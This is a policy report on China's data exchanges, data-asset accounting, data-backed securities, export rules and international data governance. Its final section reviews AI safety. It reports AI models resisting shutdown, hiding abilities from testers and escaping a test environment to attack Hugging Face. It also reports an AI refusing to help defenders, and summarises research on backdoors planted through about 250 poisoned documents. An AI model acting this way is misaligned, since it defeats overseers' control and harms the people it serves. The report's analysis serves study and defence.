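Researchers can learn from interviews why a firm avoids an exchange, but not whether a city with an exchange uses more data than it would have without one. To measure this, they usually compare how data spending changed at firms in cities that opened exchanges with how it changed over the same period at firms in cities that didn't. Suppose average spending rose from 100,000 to 160,000 yuan per firm in the first group and from 100,000 to 130,000 in the second. The estimated effect of the exchange would be the difference between the two increases, or 30,000 yuan per firm.

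That estimate is right only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the exchanges. Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen opened exchanges in 2021 and 2022 because they already had large digital industries, whose spending on data would probably have grown faster anyway. A study could check whether the groups grew at the same rate before 2021. But it would also have to separate the effect of the exchanges from the effects of the crackdown on internet companies, the new data laws and the boom that followed ChatGPT, which all came within about two years of the openings and affected digital cities most.

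*Neither Consent nor Property* uses a simulated economy, where the researchers can add or remove an exchange and leave everything else unchanged. They assume that an exchange makes it easier to match buyers with sellers and to write contracts, through standard forms, identity checks and continuous auditing. Even with these advantages, only 3.58 percent of simulated trade took place on the exchange, which is within outside estimates of 2 to 5 percent for the real market.

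The match suggests that the assumptions are reasonable, but it does not prove them correct. The official share for 2024, about 19 percent including registered transactions, was also much higher. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how an exchange with real advantages could stay small than of how much the actual exchanges have helped their cities.

### Data on the balance sheet

A company may gain from dealing with an exchange even if nobody buys its data. It may collect a subsidy or show that it has followed policy, and a certificate helps it present its data to accountants and lenders as an asset. Presenting data this way has become more attractive since the Finance Ministry's rules on data took effect in January 2024.

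The USCC explains that under international and American accounting rules, a company treats the cost of generating its own data as an expense in the year it spends the money. China's rules let companies record that cost as an asset and spread it over several years.

For example, a logistics company might spend 6 million yuan at the start of 2026 on cleaning and labelling its lorry records. Each year it has 20 million yuan of revenue and 12 million of other costs. If it records the data as an asset with a useful life of three years, it charges 2 million yuan a year. Leaving tax aside, its profits would be:

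| Year | Cost treated as an expense | Cost recorded as an asset |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2 million yuan | 6 million yuan |
| 2027 | 8 million yuan | 6 million yuan |
| 2028 | 8 million yuan | 6 million yuan |
| Total | 18 million yuan | 18 million yuan |

The company spends and earns the same total whether or not it records the data as an asset. But if it does, its 2026 profit is three times as high, and it has 4 million yuan more in assets at the end of that year. If it would otherwise have 40 million yuan in assets and 28 million in debts, its debts would fall from 70 to about 64 percent of its assets. A lender with a limit of 65 percent could then approve a loan, although the company has sold no data and has no additional cash.

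By December 2025, 136 companies listed on China's stock markets had recorded 3.8 billion yuan of data assets, according to the USCC, an average of about 28 million each. Telecom operators and iFlytek recorded some of the largest amounts. Ding found that most companies recorded between a few million and some tens of millions of yuan, too little to change their balance sheets much.

Most of these listed companies recorded their data as an intangible asset rather than as inventory, which suggests that they plan to use it themselves or license it, not sell it outright.

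By March 2026, 417 unlisted companies had recorded data assets, 56 more than a year earlier. Over 300 of the 417 were local state-owned companies. Private firms have been less enthusiastic. *China is Making Data an Asset* (Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub, 2025), a seminar announcement, lists their concerns as complicated compliance, difficult valuation and data security. The authorities kept up the pressure on companies in 2026, formally urging them to recognise data on their balance sheets (Li, *China tasks data brokers with unlocking economic value, boosting AI*, 2026).

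The recorded cost of data does not show what a buyer would pay for it. Ding explains that estimates of future income are not much better, because they depend on subjective assumptions. The USCC notes that the owner of a music catalogue, by contrast, can point to years of royalties.

Treating data as an asset could reduce its circulation. A professor of digital governance in Beijing asked Stokols how data could properly be used for other purposes once it had become a tradable asset. Sheng Jing, who manages data-asset innovation at the Beijing exchange, told Ding that banks struggle to track whether data loses its relevance or passes to someone else after they have made a loan. A cautious bank might therefore want the borrower to stop sharing the data, although the state wants many companies to use it at once.

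### Borrowing against data

Local financing vehicles went further and used data to raise money from investors. In an ordinary asset-backed security, a lender bundles assets that produce regular payments, such as car loans, and sells investors the right to those payments. In most data-backed securities, the borrower pledged its data, but investors relied on the borrower's other income and on a guarantor for repayment. The best-known early issue had the top credit rating, AAA, largely because China Zheshang Bank guaranteed it.

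The USCC reports that even the first security that relied only on income from data, a 532 million yuan issue in May 2026, had a guarantee from a state-owned financial company. Investors could therefore buy it without closely assessing the data.

These securities appealed to the vehicles because Beijing had restricted their other borrowing and local governments were earning less from land sales. Caixin's *China Halts Data-Backed Securities to Curb Local Debt Arbitrage* (2026) reports that regulators feared the vehicles were using data to disguise debt. The AI-generated digest published with the article describes an intermediary that offered to organise ten vehicles in one region. Each would pledge its data to borrow 50 to 100 million yuan from a trust company for two to three years.

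The digest also gives figures for the growth of the market:

| | 2025 | 2026, before the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Securities issued | 11 | 21 |
| Money raised | 4.59 billion yuan | 15.4 billion yuan |
| Applications accepted by stock exchanges | 48 | 206 |
| Planned issuance | 101 billion yuan | 414 billion yuan |

If the digest is accurate, borrowers planned to raise almost 14 times as much in less than half a year as the data exchanges traded in all of 2024. Demand for data cannot explain a gap that large.

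In April regulators told underwriters to limit applications for the securities, with little effect. On 9 May the research institute of the National Audit Office published a warning about distorted prices for data assets, gaps in the law and security risks. In early June the stock exchanges told underwriters to stop filing new applications. The halt applies only to the securities, so companies may still record data as an asset, pledge it for a bank loan and list it on a data exchange.

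The episode weakens certificates and registered assets as evidence that a market for data is developing. Ding concludes that many local state-owned companies were attracted less by a lasting data business than by new ways to borrow. A vehicle can complete every step, from compliance report to listing, without looking for a developer or anyone else who wants to use its data.

### The government's answer

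The NDA treats many of these problems as signs of an unfinished market. Companies that avoid exchanges because they are unsure of their rights can settle them through registration, and buyers who cannot find suitable products can search more widely on linked platforms. Xinhua's *China establishes data-focused new central SOE to unlock data value* (2026) describes the central authorities' pledge to build an "open, shared and secure nationally integrated data market". As part of the same effort, the new National Data Group is to supply AI developers with datasets and corpora.

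There is some evidence for this view. He and Arcesati thought setting ownership aside and guaranteeing rights of use had already helped increase trading by 2023. The NDA's linked network is also young. At the end of 2025 the agency's head, Liu Liehong, counted at least 4,000 connected exchanges, infrastructure operators and data merchants, together offering more than 13,000 products, or about three each. The agency plans to extend the infrastructure to large and medium-sized cities by 2028 and finish most construction in 2029.

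Clearer rules would probably help the car-park company, which wanted to use its data commercially but could not get legal approval. They would do less for the food-delivery company, which has good reason to keep its records from competitors. Registration might even make that company more confident about withholding them, since a certificate of its right to hold the data also supports its right to refuse access.

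### Use before trade

Chen Hongmin, in *数据产业的培育，需要一场"能力建设长跑"* (2026), questions whether turnover is the right measure. Chen, who is deputy head of an industry research institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argues that labour, land and technology all developed in the same three stages. People first used them for their own benefit, then shared them with those they knew, and only later traded them widely. Farmers, for example, worked their own land and exchanged labour with neighbours at harvest before there were recruitment channels and labour laws. Chen says trade creates the most value but needs clear property rights, trusted prices and courts that enforce contracts. If the government tries to skip a stage, little will be traded on the venues it sets up.

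Chen places most Chinese data in the first stage, with sharing growing quickly. Huatai Paper combined its own data and cut its purchasing costs by 12 percent, the money tied up in stock by 20 percent and delivery times by 30 percent. The appliance maker Midea saved 700 million yuan by using generative AI and software agents throughout its business. That is almost two-thirds of the Shanghai exchange's 2023 turnover, but it would not appear in any figure for data trade. The savings also depended on the software and on changes in how people worked, so they do not measure the value of Midea's data.

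Chen's evidence of data sharing is a 2026 national competition that attracted more than 29,000 teams. Over 60 percent of the projects used newer kinds of exchange, such as trading data for orders or services. But as Chen acknowledges, most entrants were state-owned companies and research institutes, and the leading private platforms took little part. The competition is therefore a poor guide to what those platforms do with their data.

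Chen advises building industry data spaces and helping companies use their own data before pressing them to trade it. A company that has learned to use its own data will discover what it lacks, and will usually look first for similar data from its own industry. For AI, this would favour shared industrial datasets. For example, manufacturers might pool photographs of faulty welds to train an inspection model long before any of them sold the photographs outside the group.

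This account explains low turnover better than it explains why companies avoid the exchanges in particular. The NDA estimates that Chinese companies traded more than four times as much data outside the exchanges as on them in 2024. Chen might count some of those deals as sharing, since he includes data exchanged under agreements between two parties. But many are ordinary sales, such as credit reports and database subscriptions.

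A mature market does not always need a central venue. China's labour market has the recruitment channels and laws that Chen describes, yet most employers still hire by signing a contract with each worker. The data market could develop in the same way, with companies widely using the state's registration system and standard contracts but still selling most data directly to each other.

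## What the exchanges mean for international data rules

A foreign company that wants Chinese data can sign a contract directly with the owner, as most Chinese companies do. China's export rules apply when the data leaves the country, whether or not an exchange handled the deal.

### How data leaves China

The export rules cover personal information and the security-sensitive data that Chinese law calls "important data." Cory reports that, according to the CAC, companies may send any other data abroad freely.

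The procedure for exporting personal information depends mainly on how many people the data describes. Under provisions that the CAC issued in March 2024, most companies need no procedure to export ordinary personal information on fewer than 100,000 people in a year. A company exporting data on 100,000 to 1 million people must either sign the CAC's standard contract with the foreign recipient and file it, or get a certificate from an approved body. A company exporting data on more than 1 million people must pass a CAC security assessment. For sensitive information such as health records, the assessment is required from 10,000 people. Important data needs an assessment whatever the volume.

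Suppose the hospital with 50,000 labelled scans finds a buyer in Germany. If anyone could identify the patients, the hospital needs their separate consent and a security assessment. If it removes everything that could identify them, the scans are no longer personal information and the hospital needs no approval, unless the authorities treat them as important data, which the hospital may not know. One article of the 2024 provisions tells companies to identify and declare important data themselves, but also lets them skip the assessment if no regulator has told them that their data is important. DigiChina's analysts, whom Cory cites, found no guidance that reconciles the two rules.

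Manufacturers have the same problem. Industrial guidelines that took effect in April 2025 cover data on integrated circuits, key software and electronic components, so photographs from a chip factory could need an assessment. Cory expects China to use the category more often for AI training data.

Free-trade zones make it easier to export data. A zone can publish a negative list of data that needs one of the export procedures, and companies there may export anything else without them. Tianjin published the first list in May 2024, according to CTILS. By June 2025 Beijing, Hainan, Shanghai and Zhejiang had followed, and the lists covered 17 sectors. The CAC has confirmed that one zone's list also applies in the others. The zones must follow the national classification of data, so they cannot exempt important data by leaving it off a list.

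Listing a product on an exchange does not exempt anyone from these rules. In its 2023 guidelines, the Shanghai exchange tells sellers to assess security risks, divide responsibilities and get official consent before they transfer important data, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). The rules also apply when someone abroad queries data through an interface, because the CAC counts access from abroad as an export.

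An exchange can help a small seller through the procedure, and Shanghai wants more such help. Measures the city issued in October 2026 support platforms that assess whether a data product complies with the rules at home and abroad, 第一财经 reported. The authorities do enforce the rules, and in September 2025 they penalised the fashion house Dior for sending personal information to its French parent without approval.

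### Foreign data on the Shanghai exchange

The Shanghai exchange's international board for cross-border trade had attracted more than 30 foreign data merchants and listed nearly 200 products by its second anniversary in April 2025, according to China Daily's *Shanghai Data Exchange grows to be an international data hub* (2025). There seems to be no later public count. The exchange had more than 2,700 total listings by mid-2024, so the board's share was around 7 percent.

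The article names two foreign products, esports data from Stream Hatchet and supply-chain intelligence from Speeda. A game publisher or a purchasing department might subscribe to these, but neither is a corpus for training a language model. The article mentions no completed sale and no purchase by a foreign AI developer.

Shenzhen's data exchange publishes a figure for cross-border trade. CTILS reports that the total had reached 312 million yuan by March 2025, with more than 60 million added in the previous four months. At that pace, the total would grow by about 180 million yuan a year, less than 4 percent of the exchange's turnover in 2023. The figure does not separate imports from exports, or training data from other products.

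A foreign developer could probably buy a dataset on these exchanges. The USCC notes that buyers must register, which usually requires a company and a named legal representative, and considers these requirements modest. But a foreign buyer also takes on the uncertainty about important data, and some Chinese training data is free. The robot maker AgiBot and others have released open datasets of robots at work, which a robotics laboratory abroad can download without registering in China. Cory, citing RAND, attributes these releases to state pressure to share data across the industry.

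Chinese developers import a great deal of data, also mostly without paying. MiniMax, for example, used Common Crawl, a foreign archive, for M3. No developer has reported buying a foreign corpus on an exchange.

China's weather service offers the clearest example of data trade in both directions. On 30 October 2026 it opened a centre in Shanghai that offers foreign users products such as analyses of the global atmosphere, according to 第一财经. The centre also has a zone for processing foreign weather data for researchers and for Chinese companies abroad. Weather records could be used to train forecasting models, and public agencies pass this data to each other without needing an exchange.

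### How the European and American rules differ

Under the European Union's Data Governance Act, a data intermediary, meaning a company that connects data holders with users, must notify a national authority, stay neutral between them, and not use the data for its own purposes. The Data Twenty similarly aims to stop exchanges acting as merchants, but the European rule is law. CTILS reports that only 11 organisations had applied to become intermediaries by October 2024, so official recognition has not been enough to create a busy market in Europe either.

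The EU's AI Act regulates a later stage by requiring developers to publish a summary of their training data, as MiniMax did for M3. This requirement covers any general-purpose model offered in the EU, even one trained in Shanghai, but it does not restrict where developers buy data.

The United States restricts data sales based on the buyer's location. Executive Order 14117 and a Justice Department rule treat the transfer of Americans' bulk sensitive personal data to "countries of concern", including China, as a matter of national security. The rule, in force since April 2025, bars data brokers from selling Chinese buyers health data on more than 10,000 Americans, even if the seller has removed the patients' identities.

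The differences are easiest to see in a sale of 50,000 scans from which the hospital has removed the patients' identities.

| Rules | What they regulate | Effect on the sale |
|---|---|---|
| China's Data Security Law, Article 33 | The sale, if an intermediary takes part | The exchange or broker checks both parties and the origin of the scans |
| China's export rules | The data's departure from China | A Chinese hospital needs no approval unless the scans are important data |
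| EU Data Governance Act | The intermediary's conduct | The intermediary may not use the scans for itself |
| EU AI Act | The developer's disclosure | The developer of a general-purpose model reports that it used private data from third parties |
| US bulk-data rule | The destination | A broker may not sell scans of Americans to a Chinese developer |

For this dataset, the American rule is stricter than the Chinese one, although China's data export rules overall are among the most restrictive in the world. A Chinese developer could not avoid the American rule by buying the scans on the Shanghai exchange, because the rule binds the American seller wherever the sale takes place. Cory expects that as both countries treat more personal data as a security matter, other governments and companies may have to choose sides.

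### The World Data Organization

China has also tried to shape the rules that other countries adopt. The Data Twenty base China's international policy on its Global Data Security Initiative and call for resistance to "data hegemony", a reference to American power over data. In 2024 China added a Global Cross-Border Data Flow Cooperation Initiative. Cory wrote in April 2026 that nothing further had come of it, and the USCC's staff found that neither initiative had gained much support.

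The latest attempt is the World Data Organization (WDO), which opened in Beijing on 30 March 2026. *China inaugurates World Data Organization in Beijing* (Cheng, 2026) describes it as a non-governmental, non-profit body that aims to become an influential centre for data governance by about 2030. Its members include companies, universities and think tanks. Cory reports more than 200 members from over 40 countries at the founding assembly, but in October Xinhua put the membership at just over 100. The two figures may count different things, such as sign-ups and completed memberships, but they give no evidence of growth since the launch.

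The title of SESEC's *World Data Organization Launches in Beijing as "WTO for Data"* compares the new body to the World Trade Organization. The comparison overstates the authority of the World Data Organization (WDO), since the World Trade Organization's members are governments and customs territories bound by treaty. *Behold! The World Data Organization*, by the newsletter writer onibaba, reports that the WDO has not published its charter and that membership is voluntary and non-binding, with equal votes.

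The law-firm blog Alston Privacy suggests that the WDO could become an alternative to the EU's adequacy decisions, which let personal data flow to countries with good enough protection, or to the Cross-Border Privacy Rules, a certification scheme for companies. Adequacy decisions work because European law gives them force, whereas a WDO certificate would change little for a company unless governments agreed to accept it.

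The organisation is close to the Chinese state. Its chairman, Tan Tieniu, is also the Party secretary of Nanjing University. In November it organised a forum in Wuzhen with the CAC and the National Data Group, according to 高 (2026), in *世界数据组织与DONA基金会签署合作谅解备忘录*. There it signed a memorandum with the DONA Foundation on linking data infrastructure and developing standards. The foundation oversees a system of identifiers for digital objects.

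By then the WDO had five branches, for healthcare, shipping, open-source data, energy and cooperation with ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc. The state-owned Shanghai Data Group leads the shipping branch, which has seven working groups and wants countries to recognise each other's electronic trade documents. Shipping companies could agree on this practical issue without settling any larger dispute about data. The announcements so far describe plans, and none reports that a foreign government has adopted a standard.

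The USCC reports that China has also presented its accounting rules for data to the International Accounting Standards Board, whose standards most countries use in some form. The board has since added intangible assets to its work plan, but the plan does not appear to focus on data.

### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan is the best-documented follower. The Shanghai and Astana exchanges signed an agreement to align their technical and compliance requirements, according to Shine's *Shanghai, Astana ink deal to drive digital economy integration*. In August 2026, Yu Ying of the NDA said that Shanghai's experience had helped Kazakhstan build the Astana exchange, which lists data products in areas such as farming (周 (2026), in *国家数据局：首批数据领域国际合作试点在10个地方开展*).

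The two exchanges are preparing to list products on both platforms. Ak Zhaiyk, a Kazakh newspaper, reported in November 2026 that the products would include logistics data, market analysis and data for training AI, but no personal information about citizens. Eleven international suppliers were preparing to list in Astana. The exchanges have not announced a date for the full launch or an expected volume, so AI developers cannot yet buy anything through the link.

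Kazakhstan's law partly resembles China's approach, since platforms register with the state and trade processed products instead of personal data. Elordainfo.kz's *Kazakhstan begins forming a national data market* (2026) lists three concepts defined in the country's new Digital Code: "data economy", "digital data product" and the platform for trading such products. None of these is one of China's three data rights. A second Kazakh marketplace, run by the Astana International Financial Centre, drew on the practices of two American companies, Snowflake and Bloomberg, according to the centre's innovation chief (AIFC).

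Kazakhstan has taken a type of institution and some expertise from Shanghai, but it has not clearly taken China's system of rights. It is also only one country, and large markets such as Japan and the United States developed their own arrangements. Japan certifies "data trust banks" that manage personal data for individuals, and the United States relies on private data brokers.

### The dispute over China's aims

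The USCC's staff fear that China will set the international standards for valuing data, registering rights and checking quality. This would give Chinese companies an advantage because their products would already meet the rules. If an Indonesian bank accepted Chinese registration certificates, for example, a Chinese seller could use the certificate it already had, while an American seller would have to apply for one. The staff add that standards are hard to change once countries adopt them, so the United States should act early.

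The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence of adoption. China's own registration system began trial operation only in September 2026, and its courts have not yet settled what legal weight the certificates carry, so other countries would struggle to copy the standard while it is unfinished. The concern is better founded for security standards, where China works through established bodies. TC260, which wrote China's training-data standards, also represents the country on the main international committee for cybersecurity and privacy standards. Under its 2025 priorities, which Cory quotes, TC260 was to "actively lead" the development of international standards there.

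Cory is mainly concerned about state access. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to cooperate with intelligence work, no independent court can limit the state's access to a company's data, and companies do not have to disclose such access. He acknowledges that public evidence cannot show whether Beijing is deliberately collecting foreign data through Chinese companies. Jeremy Daum of China Law Translate reads the law more narrowly and doubts that it was meant to make companies actively help gather information. Cory is less concerned with the exact extent of the duty than with the absence of any check on it.

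The concern about Chinese access to foreign citizens' data applies to any Chinese company that holds such data, and an exchange adds little to it. The data usually goes straight from seller to buyer, although the state-owned exchange keeps the contract and a description of the product. The amounts of data are also small compared with what Chinese companies already collect abroad. Cory cites an estimate that Chinese platforms had about half of the e-commerce market across Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines in 2024. A government worried about this access would learn more by examining those platforms than the 200 products on Shanghai's international board.

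Chinese officials say they want a fairer market. *Cai Qi Gets a New Job* (Tracking People's Daily, 2026) translates part of a People's Daily article in which Tan Tieniu accuses the United States of defending its dominance in the name of "digital freedom" and the EU of spreading its own rules through strict laws. He argues that poorer countries supply raw data while a few rich countries and large companies keep the profits. He proposes more international consultation, joint work on infrastructure and training, and a larger role for the WDO.

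Some of China's projects fit that description. The weather centre in Shanghai is to provide early-warning products to Asian and African countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The NDA has also chosen ten places to pilot international data cooperation, including Changsha for medicine and farming in Africa and Nanning for ASEAN. But most of these are services that China provides, so they are weak evidence that foreign companies can earn money from data in China. The Kazakh link could be better evidence, since Kazakh companies are eventually supposed to sell analysis to Chinese customers.

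Tan's complaint about compliance costs also applies within China, where a foreign company may learn that its data counts as important only after it has started exporting it. China applied in 2021 to join the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries and Britain. Members must let companies transfer data across borders for business, and any restriction must serve a legitimate public purpose and go no further than necessary. If China joined on those terms, other members could challenge its data export rules, and the agreement would influence China rather than the reverse.

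## What the exchanges mean for cooperation on AI safety

Trade rules govern who may sell data and where it may go, but safety researchers care about training data because developers find it hard to remove something a model has learned in pretraining. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 suggest that choosing the data carefully can be a safeguard in itself.

### Experiments on filtered and corrupted data

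The case for filtering is clearest for open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer cannot monitor how people use a downloaded model, and a little further training can often undo its safety tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes an attempt to protect such models by never teaching them the dangerous material. The researchers used several filters to remove text on dual-use biology, knowledge that could be used for medicine or weapons, from the pretraining data and trained models on the rest. They then tried to teach the models the missing subject, as a malicious user might.

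The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on general tests, but poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, about as much text as 2,000 books. A well-funded group could train them further. Filtering also does not stop a model from using a dangerous document that a user pastes in or a search tool finds.

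Developers of biological models, which learn from genes and proteins, already rely on filtering their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants, and that the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. Other researchers have improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes, though nobody knows how capable it would have been without the filter. The paper also describes an alternative, in which the developer confines hazardous knowledge to a small part of the model during training. The developer can then give trusted users the full model and everyone else a version with that part removed.

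For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and tried to give each one a backdoor by planting corrupted documents in its training data. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. About 250 corrupted documents were enough at every model size, and the same pattern held in fine-tuning. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data.

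The models in the main tests produced only gibberish, which is a crude behaviour. The largest corpus was also less than a hundredth the size of DeepSeek V4's, so it is uncertain whether so few documents would be enough at that scale.

### What an exchange could add

If a fixed number of documents can plant a fault in a model, even a small purchase of data can matter. The legal corpus in the token-pricing example is far too small to teach V4 much law, but it could still plant a fault if someone had tampered with it.

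Suppose a research institute lists 20,000 unpublished laboratory reports on respiratory viruses on a data exchange. If someone later discovers that an intruder altered the reports, the exchange can look up the buyers and warn them.

But the seller delivers the file directly, so the exchange cannot tell which buyers received the altered version. To do that, it would need a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes whenever the contents change. An exchange could add one cheaply, although the published procedures in Shanghai and Shenzhen do not appear to require one.

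After a warning, the developer would have to find out whether its model was affected. GB/T 45654, the main training-data standard, already calls for providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find, for example by further fine-tuning. The 2024 draft of its companion, the Standardization Administration of China's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, also calls for developers to log how they handle data and to have an emergency procedure for data incidents. An exchange's warning would fit into these procedures.

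The existing checks would probably miss the tampering beforehand. If 250 corrupted documents were hidden among 50 million, a random sample of 4,000 would have only about a 2 percent chance of containing even one, and the reviewer might not recognise it. The NDA's test of dataset quality would not help much either, because it measures whether a baseline model improves, and a backdoor stays hidden until something triggers it. The test could even give excellent scores to hazardous data such as the virus reports, because a model could learn biology from them that it could not learn elsewhere.

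An exchange could refuse to list the reports, or sell them only to approved laboratories. This would be worthwhile for unpublished measurements, which a developer may have no other way to get, but would achieve little for published papers, which a crawler can collect for free. Restrictions at the source may therefore suit biological models better than chatbots, because biological models learn from specialised collections of sequences whose keepers can be identified. However, many of those collections are public and outside China, so Chinese exchanges could not control access to them.

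Most training data comes from the web, other models or direct contracts and never passes through an exchange. Even if an exchange vetted every product perfectly, these routes would stay open, and an attacker would find it easier to put a document on a website than to get it through a compliance review.

Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology support centre, said in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data and for backdoors in open-source components.

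### Whether the rules cover weapons knowledge

Chinese training-data standards concentrate on political and social harms. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654), published by the Standardization Administration of China in 2025, does not name chemical, biological or nuclear weapons in its list of risks. The closest risks it lists are the promotion of terrorism, harm to national security, and danger to another person's health. It also has a general category for anything else the law prohibits.

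An assessor could pass the virus reports without misreading the standard, because they don't promote anything or insult anyone. Similarly, the standard requires a keyword library of at least 10,000 terms, including 200 for each risk in the political group and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but none of the terms have to be about weapons.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework asks developers to exclude sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data from training. It warns, as quoted in China Daily, that broad training datasets may contain basic knowledge about such weapons, which terrorists could exploit through a model. But the framework is not binding, and the tests in GB/T 45654 do not check whether a developer has followed this advice.

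The exchanges' rules are no more specific. The Shanghai exchange bars material that is sensitive for national security, and a cautious reviewer could reject the virus reports on that ground. No published exchange rule seems to name weapons knowledge or explain how a reviewer should recognise it. The reviewers are mostly lawyers, who can trace a licence but would need a biologist to judge the content.

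### How Chinese authorities define AI safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials have used it mainly for public order and control of information. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, people close to the regulators told Graylin that this was still the working definition. They said the misuse of AI for chemical or biological weapons received comparatively little attention. AI companies generally treated safety as obeying government rules, which many already found burdensome. In the same report by Graylin and colleagues, Triolo thought this was starting to change. He pointed to a growing network of laboratories, universities and standards bodies that evaluate advanced models, with the Shanghai AI Laboratory leading the technical work.

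The latest official definition is much broader. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, prepared version 3.0 of the framework under the CAC's guidance and released it on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) groups the risks into faults in AI itself, harms from its use, and wider effects on society, including AI escaping human control. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It calls for agreed guidelines on catastrophic risks and for keeping AI under human control at all times, but its first priority is promoting AI innovation.

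Several of the framework's data risks are directly relevant to the exchanges, including unrecorded sources of training data, data poisoning, and badly controlled synthetic data. The exchanges' records could help with the first risk, but only for data that developers buy there.

China's top leaders have also begun to discuss loss of control. At the Shanghai conference, Xi Jinping called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that wants governments to coordinate on AI risk. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, this was Xi's first known mention of the risk in connection with AI specifically. But its contributors doubt that Chinese leaders worry about models with the wrong goals the way foreign safety researchers do.

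Other signs of official concern are mixed. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, reports that China's arms control white paper raised the danger of combining AI with dual-use chemicals but left out other weapons and cyberattacks. The same issue reports that a large state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. By September 2026, a headline in the newsletter said the AI regulator was flagging both loss of control and AI-enabled biological risks. Official concern has evidently grown, but the requirements for launching a chatbot have not caught up.

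### Openings for cooperation

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, is China's largest new institution for AI cooperation. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil, but no major Western democracy did. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), WAICO aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The UN secretary-general attended the signing, but WAICO is outside the United Nations system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Unlike the World Data Organization, it has governments as members, so its decisions could carry more weight.

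WAICO's agenda so far is mostly about development. Graylin expects it to concentrate on training, computing power and access to data for poorer countries, and Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years. China's economic planning agency published an AI cooperation plan the day after the signing. According to a state engineering centre's weekly bulletin, the plan lists the supply of good data and joint work on safety as separate actions. Nobody appears to have proposed it, but WAICO could one day ask its members to keep records of where training data comes from. Kazakhstan, whose exchange is linking up with Shanghai's, would be an obvious place to try this.

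Speakers at the Shanghai conference proposed shared terms for AI incidents. They argued that countries with different laws could still agree on how to classify an incident, what to report and which cases are urgent. They cited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as a precedent, in which the American and Soviet navies, though still adversaries, agreed on signals and conduct. A recent case shows why common terms might be useful. After an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, defenders used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 because an American one had refused to help.

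A shared vocabulary could include terms for tampered training data, so that a warning about a dataset would mean the same thing in Beijing and London. China would first need to improve its domestic vocabulary. TC260's guidelines for grading AI incidents do not explicitly cover the risks of the most advanced models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

Mutual recognition of tests has more official backing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, told the first meeting of an official group he chairs that it should explore ways for countries to accept each other's evaluation results. Several people Graylin met also supported, unprompted, an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. These proposals concern tests of finished models, while for datasets China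 is still trying to get its own regions to accept one another's results.

Scientists have gone further than officials on biological misuse. At a meeting in London in April 2026, the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin joined Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in a statement urging countries to act together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse (Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026)). Agreeing on filters for hazardous biology text would suit this group, because each side would have to share its criteria but not its data.

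### Mistrust and the draft export controls

Chinese participants in Shanghai told Graylin that they were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. American analysts have the same doubt about China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, thinks Beijing is largely unwilling to make firm international commitments on AI safety and keep them. Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful, and saw a more practical framework for discussing AI after the two presidents met in May.

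Each side also regards the other's export controls as evidence of bad faith. Version 3.0 of the framework lists export controls by "certain countries" among AI's inherent safety risks, because they can cut off chips and software. Some Chinese developers argue that a chip shortage makes laboratories cut back on safety testing. That may be true, but companies that want more chips also have an interest in making this argument.

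On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse. Concordia AI wrote in its headline that the draft did not mean the end of open-weight models.

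In a joint safety test, a foreign institute could probably question a restricted Chinese model through an interface without a licence, but if it needed a copy of the model to look for a backdoor in the parameters, the developer might need permission to send one. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) reports that exports of the listed technologies must be registered in advance until the final list takes effect, so a developer cannot avoid the controls by exporting early. Training data would fall under the separate rules for personal and important data.

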